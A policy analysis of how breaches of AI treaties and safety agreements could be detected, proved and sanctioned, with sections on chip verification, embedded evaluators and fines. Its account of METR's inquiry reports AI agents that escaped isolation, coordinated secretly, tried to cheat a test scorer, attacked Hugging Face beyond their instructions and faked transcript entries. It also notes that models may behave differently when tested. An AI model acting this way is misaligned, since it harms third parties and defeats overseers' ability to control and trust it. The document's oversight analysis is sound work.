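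If Brennock were Chinese, China could veto the inspection or, if inspectors found an illegal model, the ruling. The United States would have the same protection, because the draft doesn't stop an accused Council member from voting. In the penalty model, p (the chance of a ruling against a guilty party) is zero for a country that can veto the ruling, so no Council penalty would deter it.

Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement to reflect who holds the power. They are probably right that neither government would sign a treaty under which others could outvote it. The veto matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors from both countries are already present. Each country also keeps its own intelligence effort and receives everything the technical body learns. If both governments would rather slow down together than race, as in the assurance game, reliable information might be enough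 to keep them to the agreement. But a country suspected of hiding a site can block the inspection that would reassure its rival.

Protective actions are the most dangerous part of the draft. The Council reviews each one afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, a promise that a nuclear-armed country is unlikely to keep after a rival has bombed one of its data centres.

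### Keeping the research list up to date

A compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. The technical body's research division, which has a representative from each member country, sorts this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. Scientists can ask the division which category a project falls into.

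Suppose a university group in Canada finds a way to train the same model with a seventh of the compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a similar gain, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can restrict the Canadian work immediately, but the restriction lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. China has less access to advanced chips, so it might gain most from the new method and let the restriction lapse.

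The treaty could reverse the default and keep an emergency restriction in force until both countries agreed to lift it. But one country could then block harmless research indefinitely, so scientists would need a way to challenge the restriction.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates finding a breach from punishing it. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. If inspectors think a country has broken its obligations, the agency's 35-country board, where no country has a veto, votes on the evidence. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

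International enforcement worked against Iran, but slowly. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. At that speed, an AI developer accused of an illegal training run could release several more generations of models before anyone punished its government.

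The board found Iran in breach of its obligations again on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack in advance, so the vote probably didn't cause it. But the case suggests a country that has decided to use force won't wait for the proper body to choose a punishment.

The lesson for AI is that a broad group of countries should decide what happened, even if a smaller group controls the penalties. China could then veto sanctions over Brennock but could not suppress the finding. The analogy fails when it comes to penalties. The Security Council can punish Iran or North Korea, but the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are permanent members and can veto any penalties against themselves.

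### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for starting an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The convention's 41-member executive council then has 12 hours to block the inspection if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

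Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Their draft instead lets either the United States or China block an inspection alone. Adopting the convention's rule would improve the draft a lot, but it would require a much larger Council and might keep both countries from signing.

Even so, no member has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone has cleaned up the site, the result embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

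Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury, but it asked the Chemical Weapons Convention's experts to analyse the poison rather than inspect Russian sites. They confirmed the British laboratory's identification of the substance without having to rule on who was responsible. An international AI body could similarly examine evidence that a country already held after an attack. Governments might be more willing to request this than to demand entry to each other's data centres.

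Chemical weapons also had almost no commercial value, so the companies that had to open their plants to inspectors had no profitable weapon to protect. A frontier AI developer would have to let foreign inspectors into the place where it builds its main product.

### How the trade court lost its judges

The loser of a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute can't veto the result. A panel of experts hears the case, and its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the losing country doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

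A country could also appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. New appointments required consensus, and the United States blocked them, complaining that the body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. In December 2019, the number of members fell below three. Since then, a country that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that no longer functions. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute for disputes among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined.

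The draft agreement has the same weakness. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term. If China or the United States refused to agree on a successor, there might be nobody to make emergency changes to the research list. A simple safeguard would keep the old Director-General in office until a successor took over.

WTO remedies would suit AI badly because they usually require a country to change its future behaviour and don't compensate others for past harm. A government can drop an illegal tariff, but a developer that has trained an illegal model still has the model and what it learned from building it.

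### Leaving, or letting the agreement end

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A country can leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. It remains subject to protective action after it leaves. A government that has decided to race would have little reason to give notice on those terms.

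Finke would let members withdraw from the agreement with only 4 months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, a worried member could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the members couldn't agree on them by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country that expected to win a race could therefore refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Under the other draft, deadlock would keep the limits in place, which helps a country that is happy with them.

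One possible condition for lifting the limits is a period without serious AI incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident, and that a quiet period under the limits wouldn't prove it was safe to remove them. Another possible condition is approval by a council of experts, though governments may resist giving outsiders this power.

Older treaties offer little help, because none of those in Finke's survey specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a country can leave. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States still considers it a member that is violating the treaty. An AI agreement would need someone to rule on whether a country had left properly, as well as whether it had cheated while it was a member.

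### Diplomacy in autumn 2026

After their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

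VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two China specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*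 (2026)).

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. That rules out anything like the Executive Council while he is president. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that his government wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. China risks little by taking that position while the United States refuses to negotiate binding rules, so it is weak evidence of what China would sign.

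The US–China dialogue has no procedure for ruling on disputes. If the United States reported that a Chinese AI agent had shut down a hospital and China denied it, the dialogue would carry both statements, but nobody would decide who was right. The dialogue could still prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The Paris call of 9 November includes more of what an adjudicator would need. The developers that signed promised to let qualified independent experts test their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. Governments and developers also agreed to build a common framework for evaluations, publish results that aren't sensitive and strengthen warnings about serious incidents (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)).

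Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan had taken part in the talks, but BetaKit's list of signatories does not include Britain or Japan.

The Paris Call doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had kept its promises. Its signatories will only study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement. Promises to report often fail without enforcement. Finke notes, for example, that by September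 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted plans due that February.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles after a meeting hosted by King Charles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Under one of them, as quoted by The National, developers and the businesses using their models should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". After an accident, a developer and its customer could easily disagree about what was foreseeable and what share is proportionate. Nobody is appointed under the principles to settle such a dispute, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

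Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and planned to outline his ideas at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and has no tribunal. A smaller coalition could move ahead without the two countries, and its members could at least agree on a panel to settle disputes over common tests. The reported plans don't mention such a panel, and without the United States or China, the panel's rulings would apply to few frontier developers.

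## How would a breach be found and proved?

The accused developer will hold most of the evidence, whether a treaty council, a regulator or an industry panel hears the dispute. If Larkfield releases a new model surprisingly early, Brennock may suspect Larkfield of breaking a limit. To prove it, someone has to examine Larkfield's records, test its model or talk to its staff.

| Evidence | What it can help prove | What it cannot show |
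|---|---|---|
| Chip records and inspections of data centres | How much computing a known site did | What happened at an undeclared site, or how dangerous the model is |
| Capability tests | That a model can do something the rule restricts | That it can't do it, or how the developer trained it |
| Internal logs and interviews | When a new model began to help with research, and how much | Work that left no record and that the interviewed staff didn't know about |
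| Whistleblowers | That someone hid or misreported something | The full extent, unless records back them up |

### Counting chips

To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors first have to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three firms make the fast memory they need.

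Chips that are already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments should be able to find more. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail before other kinds of monitoring do, because dangerous training runs may come to need fewer chips.

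Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed ways for countries such as the United States and China to check on each other. Many of these methods would also suit a national regulator.

| Method | How it works | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
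|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras to check that none leave | Usable immediately, with access to the sites |
| Location checks | A chip answers signals from several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Re-running declared work | Inspectors repeat part of a job and compare the result with the developer's record | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, which doesn't exist yet |
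| Limits on connections | Groups of chips can answer users but can't exchange enough data to train together efficiently | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors | A tamper-resistant device beside each chip records or restricts its work | One version could probably be ready to add to existing chips in under two years |
| Sealed evaluations | Protected hardware runs tests that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets | Basic versions expected soon, but perhaps not secure against a hostile government |
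| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Staff describe what they did or saw | Long used in other fields |

Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They still think countries could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology.

Inspectors could combine several methods to account for a site's chip-hours. Suppose Larkfield declares 40,000 chips that ran for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify what the chips did for 80 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the other 6.4 million chip-hours amount to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is too few for a separate run above a limit of 10²⁶, but enough for nine illegal runs under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours.

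### Tests, logs and people

Proving that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes different evidence, because chip records don't show what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network without help has the skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may have given it poor tools or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Testers can also disagree over the score, as they did over GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An adjudicator also has to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Sealed evaluations could help by comparing the two models' code and parameters.

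Testing also often happens too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs.

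The adjudicator could not enforce a 60-day ban on using a new model for research by testing the model alone. It would need access logs to see when researchers or automated agents started using the model, and interviews to learn what they used it for. The agents' transcripts are useful but not fully reliable. METR found faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, all of them apparently small experiments. Developers would therefore need to keep a copy of the logs where their agents can't change it.

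If managers have hidden something, an employee may be the only person who will reveal it, and doing so takes courage. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, concealment would be harder to detect, even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

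Courts can force a company to hand over evidence that evaluators can only ask for. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though this can take years.

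### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to gather much of this evidence before anyone files a complaint. He borrowed the idea from banking. Federal supervisors work inside major banks with broad access to data, processes and staff, according to Holland & Knight. The law also lets federal examiners question a national bank's officers under oath, whereas an AI evaluator has only the access the developer agrees to give. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential because they can order a bank to change. An AI evaluator cannot order changes, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish.

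Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

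Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Withholding the architecture details could matter under a compute limit. If they include a model's size, METR couldn't use the size to calculate how many operations the training took, and would need chip records instead.

OpenAI had already tried a similar review, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

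On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two have provisionally agreed on another study of monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce have published more detailed terms.

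| Evaluator | What it may examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, internal tools and safety practices, with employee-like access | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Approval before publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, over four months with six people | Which staff Apollo can interview, and redactions of confidential evidence |
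| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, over six weeks | Which Transluce staff take part, extra access, redactions, and a ban on publishing results for internal-only models |

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of that promise. He is right, since Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these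 relationships.

Apollo's terms show how hard it can be to turn a conversation into evidence. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know about a gap in the evidence, but an adjudicator couldn't treat the refusal as proof of a breach.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

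METR's access at Anthropic had begun about seven weeks earlier, and Transluce was due to start at OpenAI. The White House Accord's signatories had until the end of the month to have an external auditor in place. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could check one well-defined claim, such as the date a new model first joined research.

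### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing so far to an investigation that an adjudicator could use. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They worked on site for six days over three visits and published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

OpenAI chose the dates the outside researchers would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The outside researchers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

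OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had somewhat more than 90% of the relevant activity. Any inspector who depends on a company's own records should run a similar check.

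METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Their instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task.

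An adjudicator could use this evidence to rule on some charges but not others. If a rule made developers responsible whenever their agents broke into another company's systems, the evidence would be more than enough to prove a breach, especially since OpenAI admits the attack happened. If the charge were that OpenAI had ordered the attack, the instructions would be strong evidence against it.

Carelessness would be harder to judge. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system by 26 June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, reset the system and let the tests restart on 7 July. That timeline would justify opening a case, but the adjudicator would need the security team's records of what it knew before the restart, because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs.

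The report would be almost useless for enforcing a training limit or a waiting period. OpenAI removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, and the inquiry didn't cover whether that model had helped create others or whether the attack was part of a pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers and wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

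OpenAI could also challenge METR's methods in a dispute. The transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. An adjudicator should have people check the original records behind every fact that could decide the case.

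### Who pays, and who chooses?

Sacks thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to judge Anthropic's competitors. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

The family tie is public knowledge. Open Philanthropy disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. The funding claim is less certain, because the article doesn't identify a grant. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, but this doesn't show that it funds METR now.

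METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. The statement addresses the charge that developers pay METR for assessments but doesn't settle the question about donors.

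METR's dependence on access may be a bigger problem than its donors. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the August report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also gave feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR deserves credit for revealing these pressures, but an adjudicator couldn't let a company accused of a breach edit the evidence.

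Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict of interest. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that period, so the figure doesn't appear to be Accenture's fee. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and they already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, which seems to rule out partnerships like Accenture's.

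Letting a company pay its inspector does less harm if the company can't choose the inspector. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how industrial plants hired pollution auditors. Normally, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experiment, some plants were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. A smoke reading is much easier to repeat than an investigation of 1,200 agents, but AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let an independent office assign the evaluators.

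### How sure does an adjudicator have to be?

An evaluator can responsibly report a risk on fairly weak evidence, as long as it explains the weaknesses. The developer can respond publicly and keep working. But the adjudicator should be much more certain before ordering a developer to stop for six months, because the developer could lose its place at the frontier.

Suppose a wrongful stop costs an innocent firm 1 unit for each week it lasts, and failing to stop a guilty firm does H units of harm. A stop of w weeks is worthwhile if the probability of a breach is above

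w / (w + H).

If H is 5, a one-week stop needs a probability of at least 17%, and a 26-week stop needs 84%.

Suppose 5% of training runs break a limit, and a monitoring system flags 90% of those but also 5% of the legal ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 45 illegal runs and about 48 legal ones. A flagged run therefore has a 49% chance of being illegal, which is enough for a one-week stop while inspectors investigate, but not for a six-month ban. If a separate check with the same accuracy also flags the run, the probability rises to about 94%, which is enough for the ban. This figure assumes the two checks are independent. If both rely on the same company log, one false entry could make both wrong.

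The hardest number to agree on is H. Someone who thinks an illegal run could lead to a catastrophe might set it at 500, which would justify even a 26-week stop on a 5% chance of a breach. A developer that considers the danger exaggerated would demand near certainty. A lower standard of proof catches more guilty firms but also punishes more innocent ones, and deterrence depends on how much likelier a firm is to be punished if it is guilty than if it is innocent. Legislators or treaty members should therefore set the standard in advance, so that the adjudicator's own fears don't determine it.

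In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court let the SEC bar a fund manager from much of the investment industry on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charges were more likely true than not. An AI agency could use that standard for fines and short stops, and require the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence for long stops.

Employees would also say less to evaluators who might later testify against their company. Aviation partly separates safety investigations from legal cases. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent the next one, and the law bars its accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Other investigators can still use the underlying facts. An AI evaluator could similarly publish its warnings and tell the adjudicator where to look, while a separate team with legal powers collected the evidence again.

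That team would need to see what the developer had removed from the public report. The adjudicator could examine trade secrets in a closed session, where an independent expert would question the evidence on behalf of the firm that complained. If the developer still refused to produce a log the rules required it to keep, the adjudicator could presume the log would have counted against the developer. Otherwise a developer that had broken the rules would be better off losing its records than handing them over.

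## What would make a developer obey a ruling against it?

Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 but obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours, because refusing the order would have broken the law. It also sent researchers and security experts to the department to work on fixes and common standards, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, which relays a Politico report.

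An adjudicator would need a similar hold over the firms it rules against. The table lists the available sanctions, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Sanction | Who can impose it today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, employees and journalists | Customers may not care |
| Expulsion | The Frontier Model Forum, and SAFA once it exists | A developer can manage without either |
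| Refused certification | Private auditors and, informally, the US government | No American law requires a certificate |
| Lost insurance | Insurers | A rich developer can cover its own losses |
| Lost government contracts | Each government, for its own purchases | Private customers can replace the revenue |
| Fines | The European Commission, and courts in states such as California | Racing may be worth more than the fine |
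| Court orders | Judges, if a law or contract covers the conduct | Slow, and sometimes hard to check |
| Loss of chips or cloud service | Suppliers such as Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and governments through export controls | Suppliers lose a customer, and export controls rarely cover domestic sales |

Publicity seems to hurt a developer less than Sacks and Zuckerberg expect. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth had accelerated since Astra's launch (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). Some customers may still have left because of the attack.

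A refused certificate matters only if someone can say what the developer failed to do. In the White House Accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers of control. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment, points out that government lawyers would strike both words from the committee's agreements because nobody could prove a breach with that wording.

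The government may be developing a stronger form of certification. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, but as of mid-October the administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models needed approval.

Losing insurance would hurt a small developer, but Anthropic could pay for most accidents itself. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. An insurer's refusal would matter much more if developers had to carry insurance by law, as American nuclear power stations do.

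The Pentagon has already tried using government contracts as leverage. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the case was still running in the summer. The designation may have cost Anthropic sales, but its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters.

Dasdan argues that voluntary agreements between competitors collapse unless a government backs them with credible sanctions. He is writing about working hours, but the reasoning also fits AI. He cites Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities that successfully share fisheries or pastures usually start with light penalties and increase them for repeated breaches. The United States has little between its weak sanctions and the drastic order it used in June, so an official who thinks a developer has committed a minor breach may have to choose between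 issuing a press release and ordering a shutdown.

### Taking away the computers

Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing from partners including Amazon and Google. Without such suppliers, it could not train models or serve customers, so losing them would be the harshest sanction on the list.

Both suppliers also build their own models. If SAFA ruled against Anthropic, and Google then cut off service to the company, Anthropic could call this a boycott by a competitor. Hospitals and businesses that use Claude would suffer too. A narrower sanction would limit the connections between groups of chips, which would stop large training runs without cutting off customers.

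The government's existing powers are poorly suited to enforcing such a ruling. Export controls can keep chips from a foreign developer, but they don't normally cover a sale between two American companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the June order relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. The order could have slowed research by shutting out foreign staff, but American staff could have kept training the next model.

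Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that the government could take similar action against any laboratory's future models. That threat gives officials some power over developers even when they aren't acting on it.

Congress could create more suitable powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, but it is aimed at sales to China. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, enough to pass many bills but short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

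### What a fine is worth

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, 3% of which is about $2 billion. By the end of October the rate was $81 billion, which would raise the maximum fine to about $2.4 billion.

But the maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $138 million, less than one day's revenue at the October rate. If Anthropic kept up that rate for the rest of the year, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.6 billion.

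Basing a fine on turnover at least avoids the worse problem of fining a loss-making developer nothing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so a fine based on profit would have been zero. Most of that loss was a non-cash charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

American fines are smaller still. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in under seven minutes.

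Whether a $2 billion fine would deter a developer depends on how much a few months' lead is worth, which nobody knows. If a lead gave a company of Anthropic's size 5% more revenue for six months, the company would gain about $2 billion in sales but, at a 10% profit margin, only $0.2 billion in profit, a tenth of the fine.

Investors might value the same lead much more highly. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If a lead raised that value by 1%, shareholders would gain $13 billion, more than six times the fine. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". His firm invested about $1.5 billion before the listing, which gives him an interest in that being true but also suggests that the firm believes it.

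These two estimates differ by a factor of 65, and neither covers a lead that becomes permanent through recursive self-improvement. The share price can't resolve the difference because it reflects much more than Anthropic's lead. The shares lost about $240 billion between their first-day high and the close, more than a hundred times the fine, even though no rival overtook Anthropic that afternoon.

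A fine also deters less when firms that race might escape punishment. If the adjudicator catches half of them and wrongly punishes 5% of firms that comply, a $2 billion fine deters racing only when the gain from it is no more than $0.9 billion.

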